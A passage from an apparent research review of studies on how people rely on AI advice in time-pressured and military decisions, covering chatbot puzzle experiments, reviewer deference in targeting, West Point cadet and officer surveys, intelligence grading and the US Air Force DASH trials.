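A deadline made people use a planning aid more often and a vehicle aid less accurately, and its effect in luggage screening depended on when the advice arrived. These results don't support a simple rule that time pressure raises reliance. The studies are also hard to compare because what counts as a short deadline depends on the task, such as 4.5 seconds for an X-ray image or 90 seconds for a missile plan.

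### Following wrong answers from a chatbot

The largest recent experiment with a time limit involves a chatbot and comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School preprint that reports three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

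Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 80 per cent of the time. They also felt more confident in their answers than people without a chatbot (77 per cent against 65), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

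The 80 per cent includes people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Participants without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the answers wrong. Those with a faulty chatbot got 68 per cent wrong, including on puzzles where they didn't consult it, so the chatbot added about 14 points of error overall. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, it added about 27 points for them, which is still a large effect but much smaller than 80.

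The second experiment tested the time limit by giving 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 people as long as they wanted. All of them had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which measured accuracy without it.

| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
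| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct overall when the chatbot was available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The time limit clearly made people less accurate, but it did not make them more likely to consult the chatbot or follow its wrong answers. People under the limit followed wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, while people without it followed right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. This difference between the groups could be due to chance, but neither group showed much ability to tell good advice from bad.

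Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The analysis behind this result covers all three experiments, but it compares only people who followed a wrong AI answer with people who rejected it and found the right one. It leaves out people who rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong answer.

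When the chatbot was wrong, people under the time limit rejected its answer and found the correct one in only 6.2 per cent of cases, about 12 points fewer than without the limit. In another 13.8 per cent, about 8 points more, they rejected its answer but made a different mistake. They followed the chatbot in the remaining 80 per cent, only about 4 points more than without the limit. The odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it rose from about 4:1 to about 13:1, mainly because people who rejected it had too little time to solve the puzzle themselves. The plausible range for this increase is wide, from almost nothing to nearly tenfold.

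An operator who rejects a wrong "hostile" label still has to work out what the aircraft is, and may not have time to do so. Training people to be more suspicious of the software would do little about that lack of time.

The chatbot was right on about half the puzzles, so people under the time limit would have scored about 50 per cent by always copying it, rather than the 39 per cent they managed. They could not have known this, because nobody told them how reliable the chatbot was. The experiment is better evidence that people judged the chatbot's individual answers badly than that they trusted it too much overall.

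Reading a chatbot's explanation also takes time, while reading a label on a radar track takes almost none. A 30-second limit may therefore have discouraged people from using the aid where a military deadline would not. Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if time ran out, so some of the lost accuracy reflects slowness rather than bad judgement.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong AI answers they consulted, while the other half rejected 20 per cent. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, they cannot tell which one helped. Military operators usually have an incentive to be right but do not get this kind of feedback.

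### Who relies on the aid

The averages in the timed experiment hide large differences between participants. Of the 485 participants, 170 consulted the chatbot once or never. The time limit cut their accuracy from 52 to 34 per cent, regardless of what the chatbot would have advised. Among the other 315, accuracy under the limit was 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow it, but the time limit did not noticeably strengthen either tendency.

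*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) likewise identifies a person's rate of overreliance, roughly how often they accept wrong advice, as a key predictor of their behavior. People who overrelied on the AI used the different types of assistance differently from people who did not. Overreliance was only marginally related to personality. An armed force could probably learn more about which operators accept wrong labels from their past decisions than from a personality test.

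In the same research, each type of assistance had a different tradeoff between accuracy and speed depending on whether people were under time pressure. A display that performs best in a trial without time pressure may therefore be the wrong choice for an operations room.

### Several checks on the same target

Armed forces rarely leave a decision to one hurried person. A target may pass from an analyst to a supervisor and then to a commander, and each can reject it. How much these reviews help depends on whether each reviewer examines the evidence or relies on the previous reviewer's approval.

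Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An analyst, a supervisor and a commander check the targets in turn, and each misses 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If they check independently, on average the analyst lets 10 wrong targets through, the supervisor lets through 2 of those, and the commander lets through 0.4. If the supervisor and the commander accept whatever the analyst has approved, all 10 get through.

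In practice, reviewers might defer on some targets and check others. The table includes one case where the supervisor and the commander each independently defer to the analyst half the time, and another where haste doubles the share of errors that each person misses.

| How the supervisor and commander work | Wrong targets approved if each check misses 20% | If each check misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
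| Always check independently | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Defer to the analyst half the time | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| Always defer to the analyst | 10 | 20 |

If each check misses 20 per cent, deferring half the time lets through nine times as many wrong targets as never deferring, though only about a third as many as always deferring. Haste also weakens independent checks. If it doubles the miss rate at all three, eight times as many errors survive. If a deadline both doubles the miss rate and makes people defer half the time, the number of wrong targets approved rises from 0.4 to 9.8, about 25 times as many, even though the same three people still approve every target.

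Even reviewers who never defer can miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 5 per cent of the 25 wrong targets that are easy to spot and 35 per cent of the 25 that are hard. The average miss rate is still 20 per cent, but 1.1 wrong targets get through instead of 0.4. Nearly all of them are hard cases, such as a civilian building that looks military in every image.

Deference can also make a staff look more efficient. If each careful check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 950 correct targets, three independent reviewers will all approve about 815 of them. If only the analyst checks, about 903 are approved, and the work takes much less time. A headquarters that counts approved targets per day would conclude that the second staff was doing better.

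### When an error becomes evidence

An approved error may also be treated as fact in later decisions. Suppose one of the surviving errors is a warehouse that the database lists as a barracks. In the surrounding district, 20 per cent of vehicles are military, and a military vehicle is four times as likely as a civilian one to visit a barracks. When the software detects a vehicle at the building, it therefore raises the chance that the vehicle is military from 20 to 50 per cent. If military and civilian vehicles are equally likely to visit the warehouse, the visit is not evidence either way, and the estimate should have stayed at 20 per cent.

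An analyst may later notice that several vehicles marked "possibly military" visit the building and conclude that it must be a barracks, even though the vehicles were marked that way because of the building's entry. NATO's rule against confirming a report with information from the same source would prevent this mistake, but only if the analyst could see where the marks came from. Commanders may also send drones to watch the warehouse, making those drones unavailable to search for the real barracks.

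A chain of inferences becomes less certain as it gets longer, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a building has a 90 per cent chance of being a headquarters. If it is, there is a 90 per cent chance that a particular unit uses it, and if that unit does, there is a 90 per cent chance that its commander is inside tonight. The chance that all three are true is 73 per cent. If each stage passes on its conclusion without its uncertainty, the last screen still shows 90 per cent. A long approval process may contain many checks on the same claim, which can remove errors, and many inferences that depend on one another, which add them.

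### Errors that nobody notices

A staff can lower its trust in an AI system only after it discovers errors. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the staff discovers 40 per cent of the errors, the staff sees only 4 errors in every 100 outputs, so the system seems to be right 96 per cent of the time.

Suppose the AI gets worse and is right only 80 per cent of the time. A staff that believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time may also have relaxed its checks, and so catch only 20 per cent of the errors. The staff would again find 4 errors in every 100 outputs, so the AI would seem as reliable as before even though it was making twice as many mistakes. In the running-estimate model that best described Strickland's students, a user who mistook an error for a right answer would raise their estimate of the aid's reliability.

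Experiments support part of this account. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and they could open the system's readings to check a diagnosis before acting on it. In one earlier study with this kind of task, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in another, 75 per cent did. Most of those who followed it had not fully checked it. People who had never seen the aid fail in training checked less than those who had.

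In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that the aid's failures affected users more than good experience with it did. An error can therefore do a lot to make people check again, but only if they can see it.

Manzey and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which users end up following wrong advice. Some don't open the relevant readings. Some see a contradictory reading and decide to trust the aid anyway. Others look at the reading without taking it in. A log of which images a reviewer opened would identify only the first group, so it could miss a reviewer under a tight deadline who opened every image but provided almost no check on the advice.

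### Correcting the wrong decision

When a plan visibly fails, a commander still has to work out which part was at fault and which adviser to doubt. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, tested how people do this in a naval computer game. They recruited 30 people who played video games and analysed the results from 26 of them.

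Each player commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against an enemy carrier group. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. Each adviser saw only its own part of the sea. The player made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds to make each one while the game kept running. An aircraft lasted at most two minutes after launch, so one sent too early might be gone when the player needed it. After two practice games, everyone played six games that counted. Half of the players also saw how confident each adviser was.

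Players saw a running score during the game and a final score at the end, so they had some warning that a game was going badly. But they could not tell from either score which decision was responsible. A carrier might be damaged because the player had launched too many aircraft two minutes earlier or too few just now.

Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but players generally scored higher if they waited and sent aircraft gradually. The timing of the attack affected the score less. After a bad game, players would therefore usually have helped themselves most by changing how they defended, and sometimes by overruling the defence adviser.

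Many players changed the attack instead. Among those who kept the same style of defence from one game to the next, early attackers often switched to attacking late after a bad game. They were much less likely to switch after a good one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Heavy losses also led players to use more defensive strategies, while mild losses had no clear effect. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence, so they held back aircraft from the attack but did not change the timing of their defence, which mattered more.

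After a failure, a staff that behaved like this might stop following good advice about when to attack but keep following poor advice about how to defend. It might then treat its next defeat as further evidence against the attack.

The experiment is too small and too confounded to establish this firmly. The 26 players produced at most 130 game-to-game changes, with several from each person. Players also had fully trained AI advisers in the medium and hard games but poorly trained ones in the easy games. Since scores were better in the easy games, players tended to do better with the worse advisers. The experiment therefore cannot separate their reactions to the advice from their reactions to the strength of the enemy.

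The games also alternated between hard and easy, and players could see the enemy's aircraft. Some of what looks like a response to the last result may therefore have been a response to the new opponent.

The claim about blame is also less certain than the change in behaviour. Parakh and Feigh asked players about the advisers but did not analyse the answers, so a player who attacked later may have been cautious without blaming the attack adviser. The "best" defence was the one that scored best in these games, and nobody has proved it optimal.

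### Measured and inferred links

Researchers have measured how deadlines affect one person's decision and how many errors one person misses. The effect of deadlines on reliance varies from task to task. In Gegoff's experiment, participants with the better aid and the fullest display missed 35 per cent of its wrong recommendations. If that rate applied to the 50 wrong targets, about 2 would get past three independent checks, and 17 or 18 would be missed if the last two reviewers deferred to the first. Manzey's results support the link between seeing an aid fail and checking it, and Parakh and Feigh offer early evidence that people correct the wrong decision after a loss.

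The effect of one person's decision on the next person's is mostly inferred, because none of these experiments passed a target from one reviewer to another. They therefore didn't measure how often a supervisor or commander defers. Supervisors and commanders plausibly defer often, since the radiologists failed to allow for shared evidence and a military reviewer also has to consider rank and the consequences of delay. The spread of an accepted error into later records is also inferred, from the way software passes on labels without the doubts about them. None of the studies followed a single error through all the steps to see whether it grew, stayed the same or was caught.

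Researchers could test this deference without much difficulty. They could give teams of three the same list of targets with known errors, show half of the teams each earlier reviewer's decision, and impose a deadline on half of each group. The number of errors left after the third review would show where real teams fall between 0.4 and 10.

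## Survey experiments and studies with cadets, officers and soldiers

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Soldiers train to decide under pressure and many know the equipment, so they may weigh AI advice differently. Some researchers have tested this by having cadets or serving personnel make a decision with advice. Others have asked officers what kind of AI they would trust, which is easier to arrange but is weaker evidence of what they would do.

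### Identifying aircraft with advice

The largest of these studies, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The data are from 2022, and the study appeared in a journal in 2024.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by features such as the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see all of the aircraft clearly. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

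The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time regardless of the description.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it would have contradicted a person's first answer about half the time. If people changed their answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

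That looks low given how poorly they did alone. In practice they identified 2.65 aircraft out of 5 on average, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing should accept advice from any adviser they believe is better than chance. But this advice was worthless, so a guesser lost nothing by ignoring it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what leads people to take advice than of whether they were right to take it.

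Describing the AI as well tested had a small effect, making people change their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often in rounds with AI advice. Among well-tested advisers, people followed the human analyst most, but among those still being tested, they followed the AI more than the human, perhaps because they expected a partly trained person to be worse than unfinished software. People with below-average trust in AI took little notice of how much it had been tested.

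Success in practice also made people less willing to change their answers. Those who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as an effect of self-confidence. But with only five aircraft and an average score close to what guessing would produce, roughly four-fifths of the variation in practice scores was luck, so some people probably gave the AI less weight because they had guessed well.

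### The curve between knowledge and reliance

Horowitz and Kahn's main claim is about how much people know about AI, which they measured with a single index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They assessed knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by what people had heard or read about AI, and experience by their programming and use of AI applications.

They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would overestimate it, and people who know a lot would understand its limits. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners become overconfident after learning the basics of a subject.

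As predicted, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell as scores on the index increased. With other factors held at their averages, it was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Familiarity showed the same pattern with a higher peak, rising from 19 to 29 per cent and then falling to 22 per cent.

The curve is least certain at its right-hand end, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that goes up to 0.9, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The statistical model also included the square of the index, so it fits a single smooth bend even if the real pattern is more irregular. But the simple averages rose and fell in a similar way, so the bend is probably not just a product of the model.

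It is harder to say that people at the top of the index relied on the AI "appropriately", as the theory claims, because someone who rejects good and bad advice alike could also have a lower rate of changing answers. The results for people who did badly in practice are more useful. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes they made after AI advice were corrections and half were new mistakes. Among those with more background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections. This suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, although it again depends on the small number of people who knew a lot about AI.

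### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, gives reason to doubt Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice. In May 2025 the three researchers ran the same experiment with 236 cadets, who identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly.

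The cadets were all taking a compulsory international relations course. Its director emailed 529 of them and offered a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey. The researchers compared the cadets who finished it with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This comparison group got 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right.

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. The table shows how often each group changed their answers, depending on how the adviser was described.

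| Description of the adviser | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The overall rates in the paper's summary statistics are about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The gap between the groups is similar in both sets of figures.

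The cadets responded to how much testing the adviser had undergone and hardly at all to whether it was an AI. This is sensible, because testing is better evidence of an adviser's reliability than whether it is an AI. But the evidence is imperfect, because "extensive testing" describes the amount of testing and not the results.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. They rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion is far more common than bias in both groups.

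### What counted as rejecting correct advice

The figures for rejected advice probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted that answer, but they report 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. These totals are close to the expected number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved an AI, which gives about 524 trials. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560. Keeping only contradictions should have removed about half of these trials.

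The researchers therefore appear to have counted participants as rejecting correct advice when the AI agreed with their correct first answer and they kept it. The size of the result also suggests this. If half of all the advice was correct, rejecting correct advice in 45 per cent of all trials means rejecting about 90 per cent of the correct advice. That would be an astonishing level of aversion, but it is unsurprising if most of these participants were already right and had no reason to change their answers.

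This removes most of the support for the claim that aversion is more common than bias. It also means the similar figures for the two groups don't show similar aversion, because the cadets were probably right on the first attempt more often, so more of their "rejections" would have been agreements.

The finding about wrong advice is better supported. The AI was wrong in about half of the trials, so the 9.0 and 3.9 per cent of all trials correspond to about 18 and 8 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong. A separate analysis in the paper, limited to wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, gives 18.2 and 8.3 per cent.

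The published counts also allow a rough estimate of whether the advice helped. If exactly half of it was correct, the public changed a wrong answer to a right one about 78 times and a right answer to a wrong one 143 times. The cadets made about 29 changes from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. The advice therefore made the public less accurate and barely changed the cadets' accuracy. Nobody has reported the exact share of correct advice, so the estimate for the cadets could easily be off by 20 trials. The public's loss is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

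### Are the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated than the public. But the well-tested and half-tested advisers were both right about half the time, and participants had no way to discover this. Cadets who relied more on the well-tested adviser were responding sensibly to what they had been told, but their confidence did not match how the adviser performed.

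The cadets' skill at the task also gave them more reason to keep their own answers. If a cadet and a member of the public both believe that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, they should still respond differently when it disagrees with them. The cadet, who is right 77 per cent of the time, should normally keep the first answer, while the member of the public, who is right 52 per cent of the time, should switch.

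The gap in skill may have been smaller in the test rounds than in practice. When the public changed their answers, they seem to have gone from right to wrong much more often than from wrong to right. If they had still been close to guessing, the two kinds of change would have been about equally common.

After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, the cadets were still less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. This only partly answers the objection, because a score based on five aircraft is a poor measure of skill. By a rough calculation, luck accounts for about three-fifths of the variation in scores among the cadets and three-quarters among the public. Much of the real difference in skill is therefore left unadjusted for.

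The samples also differ in ways unrelated to military training. The cadets were American and mostly men, while the comparison group came from nine countries and was mostly women. The surveys were three years apart, and in that time AI chatbots went from a novelty to something many students use every day. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, which is true of recognising a tail but less obviously true of deciding whether to believe an algorithm. West Point also selects its students, and those it admits might have resisted wrong advice before they arrived.

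Education in AI is the explanation that would matter most to an armed force, because it could copy that education. The cadets did score much higher on the index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25), and 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly. But AI background made no clear difference to whether people followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues controlled for which group they belonged to. Something about the cadets seems to have helped them, but the data don't show that it was their knowledge of AI.

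The experiment also covers only one of the two errors in automation bias, which is following wrong advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software did not flag it, since every participant identified the aircraft before seeing any advice. Operators who watch a screen until the software marks something are in a different position, as are those who see the software's label before the track.

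### Approving a strike on the word of a machine

The cadets faced no consequences for a mistaken identification. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes a more demanding test, in which Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes using a copy of a real AI targeting system. Two experiments involved a total of 2,015 people, according to Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*.

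Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that participants approved strikes more readily based on what human intelligence officers told them than on the AI system's output. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

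The study is valuable because legal scholars often assume that soldiers will approve whatever an AI system proposes, and few had tested that assumption. Shereshevsky adds that it is a single study with clear limitations.

Approving fewer AI-recommended strikes, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, is an error only if the AI's advice deserved as much weight as the officers'. A soldier who has worked with good intelligence officers but has never seen the software's record may have reason to prefer the officers' advice. This explanation fits the fact that the gap disappeared, because people who can examine the evidence depend less on who supplied it.

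The effect of collateral damage could arise even if soldiers trust the AI just as much when civilians are at risk. Suppose a soldier thinks a target is 90 per cent likely to be genuine if an intelligence officer names it and 80 per cent likely if the AI does. For a strike that endangers nobody else, the soldier might require 70 per cent and approve both targets. For a strike near a crowded building, the same soldier might require 85 per cent and approve only the officer's target. The soldier gives each source the same weight in both cases, but the difference between the sources affects the decision only when the required probability is between 80 and 90 per cent.

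The Israeli participants reacted to the AI label, but the West Point cadets did not. These results are compatible because the tasks were very different. A cadet identifying an aircraft had already formed a view before the adviser confirmed or challenged it. Someone approving a strike has to decide whether to accept another party's case for killing people, and may care who would be held responsible for a mistake.

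### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets and conscripts rarely decide which systems a force will use. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the people from whom the United States draws its generals and admirals. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers also use to find out which features of a product people care about. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. Each description combined nine features chosen at random:

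- the platform, on the ground, in the air or in space
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- how precise the technology was
- how much control people kept
- how many civilians died
- how many soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

After each description, the officer rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could compare, for example, the ratings of all highly precise systems with those of all less precise ones, and the other features would roughly balance out. Unlike a direct question, this method doesn't require officers to know, or admit, which features sway them.

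| Change in the description | Average change in trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of some human control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

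Civilian deaths mattered far more than anything else in the table. Going from the lowest number of deaths to the highest lowered ratings by about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, while maximum precision raised them by less than half a point. Officers marked down systems that killed more than about 20 civilians, no matter how much the systems helped the mission. One officer accepted civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

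Officers preferred systems that shared control with people to fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Full autonomy reduced trust most when the system's purpose was to carry out strikes. International and American regulation raised trust by similar amounts. Whether an ally or an adversary had also adopted the technology made no clear difference, which is a little surprising because politicians often justify military AI by pointing to China.

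Average trust was above the midpoint of the scale for every version of every feature that Lushenko reports except the highest number of civilian deaths, where it fell to 0.47. Some officers were more guarded in their written comments. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the ratings seem to measure something broader. Regulation doesn't make a sensor more accurate, and a system can hit exactly what its operators aimed at and still kill many civilians. Officers were probably rating how much they approved of using the system, and reliability was one of several considerations. In terms of the earlier calculations, they were combining a source's likelihood ratio with the harm of acting on it. An officer who approves of a well-regulated system may still give its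 individual outputs too much or too little weight.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to the "war room". Lushenko presents them as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers read about a technology used by forces in a war already under way. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, a 2024 article about a survey that also varied nine features, he described the subject as willingness to work with AI "on the battlefield". He acknowledges that researchers who doubt the link could repeat the survey using scenarios about strategic decisions. He also notes that some random combinations of features may look unrealistic, and that survey respondents are not as tired or anxious as a commander in a crisis.

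### What worries soldiers about their information

In a US Army Research Laboratory survey, Raglin and colleagues asked 26 soldiers from Fort Irwin, California, to rank devices, information, networks and displays by how much uncertainty in each would concern them. This comes a little closer than the other surveys to comparing AI with all the other things that can go wrong, but none of them asked for that comparison.

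The soldiers ranked the information, the network, the display and the devices by how much each concerned them in two imagined missions. In one, they escorted a supply convoy to a city after a briefing that mentioned few threats. Thirteen soldiers were most concerned about the information, nine about the network, three about the display and one about the devices. Random ranking would have put each one first for six or seven soldiers on average.

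The pattern was less clear in the other mission, where the soldiers defended a valley of farming villages against a militia, using threat reports from several sources. Ten soldiers ranked the information second most concerning, and ten ranked the display least concerning. The soldiers were divided on the network, with equal numbers ranking it most concerning and second least concerning.

Raglin and colleagues conclude that soldiers were generally most concerned about information, followed by devices, networks and displays. The convoy results don't fit that order well, since only one soldier put devices first and nine put them last. The categories also overlap, so a soldier worried about missing reports might choose "information" for the gap or "network" for its cause.

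The low concern about displays is the result most relevant to AI. When software has attached one aircraft's identity to another's track, the devices and the network may be working correctly, and the operator sees an ordinary symbol with no sign of the error. Soldiers who rank displays last may be right that displays rarely fail, or they may not have noticed the failures. A survey of 26 people about imagined missions cannot show which is true. It also measured only concern, and none of the soldiers had to decide how much to discount a report.

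### Reading a letter and a number

Intelligence grades are meant to show how much to discount a report. NATO uses a letter to grade the source and a number to grade the information, but this helps only if readers interpret the grades in the same way and treat the two grades separately.

In a 1975 study, *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, Michael Samet tested how US Army officers interpreted the grades. Different officers attached quite different probabilities to the same grade. When they judged whether a report was true, the number grading the information influenced them more than the letter grading the source.

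Disagreement about what a reliability rating means can change a decision. Suppose 20 per cent of the vehicles in an area are hostile, and a source rated B, or "usually reliable", reports that a particular vehicle is hostile. An officer who takes the rating to mean that the source is right 70 per cent of the time should put the chance that the vehicle is hostile at 37 per cent, while one who takes it to mean 90 per cent should put it at 69 per cent. Both would be reasoning correctly, and they wouldn't notice that they had interpreted the rating differently because both see the same letter.

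*Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, a 2019 review by Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, discusses evidence that the people who assign the grades also tend to match the source's letter with the report's number. They give B2 or C3 far more often than a mixed grade such as B4. Some matching is expected, because good sources send more true reports, but it becomes a problem when an analyst bases the number on the letter.

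A reader who treats the two marks as separate evidence then counts the source's record twice. If a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a source that is right 80 per cent of the time reports it, the chance should rise to 80 per cent. But if the analyst writes "probably true" only because the source is good, and the commander treats that mark as further evidence of the same strength, the commander puts the chance at 94 per cent. The radiologists made the same mistake with the X-ray and the AI.

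Irwin and Mandel argue that the standard schemes hide the subjective part of the judgement instead of guiding it. They recommend that analysts state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with the people who collect it, and revise the evaluation as new information arrives. Revising it would address a weakness in the NATO grades, which don't fall as a report gets older.

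A probability from an AI system avoids the ambiguity of words but can bring back the double counting. If a classifier's 80 per cent already accounts for its radar's reliability, an analyst who lowers the figure because the radar is poor counts the radar's faults twice. An analyst who doesn't know whether the figure accounts for those faults can't tell whether to adjust it.

### Stated trust and behaviour

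There is little evidence that a questionnaire can identify which members of an armed force will rely too much on AI. Army aviators' stated trust was not clearly related to how much they used automation, and the studies of aircraft identification offer little more support.

Kahn and colleagues asked participants whether they found AI exciting, sinister, dangerous or more accurate than people, and combined the answers into a measure of trust. This measure did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI and also more worried about its dangers. The two groups had nearly the same overall trust scores (0.61 against 0.59), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

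Horowitz and Kahn report that people with more favourable views of AI were more likely to rely on it. But in their statistical models, which control for knowledge, practice scores and other factors, people with more favourable views were slightly less likely to change their answers in response to AI advice. The direction of this result may depend on how they coded the scale. The relationship was weak, and in two of the four models it could have been due to chance.

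Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argued that officers can approve AI they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. Approving such a system isn't irrational, because a superior may have ordered the officer to adopt it, or the alternative may be worse. An officer with two minutes and no other source will probably use the AI's answer, regardless of what they said about it in a survey.

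The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield* describes a project that put people into realistic simulations involving lethal force and recorded what they chose. The results suggested that people exposed to an AI system's data may not always give it any consideration, although most researchers assume they will.

A study could collect both kinds of evidence from the same people with little extra effort. The officers Lushenko surveyed could rate a system, then use it on cases with known answers, including some where its advice is wrong. That would show whether officers who rate the system 4 out of 5 accept more of its mistakes than those who rate it 2.

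## Exercises and trials with AI-supported military staffs

In exercises, serving personnel use working software to do something close to their real job, usually in teams and under time pressure. This makes exercises more realistic than most of the experiments, but harder to learn from, because the people, the scenario and the software may all change from one run to the next. The organisation that runs an exercise also decides which results to release, and a force that wants money for a tool has a reason to publish the best score.

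### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). At two-week events in Las Vegas, software companies and a military coding team built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat. The teams tested the tools with the managers in a simulated battle.

US and Canadian battle managers and four companies took part in DASH 1 in April 2025. The AI tools worked out which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible, permitted and desirable for a given object. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the battle managers went through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools.

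DASH 2, held in July, focused on choosing a weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official results. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, gave other results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

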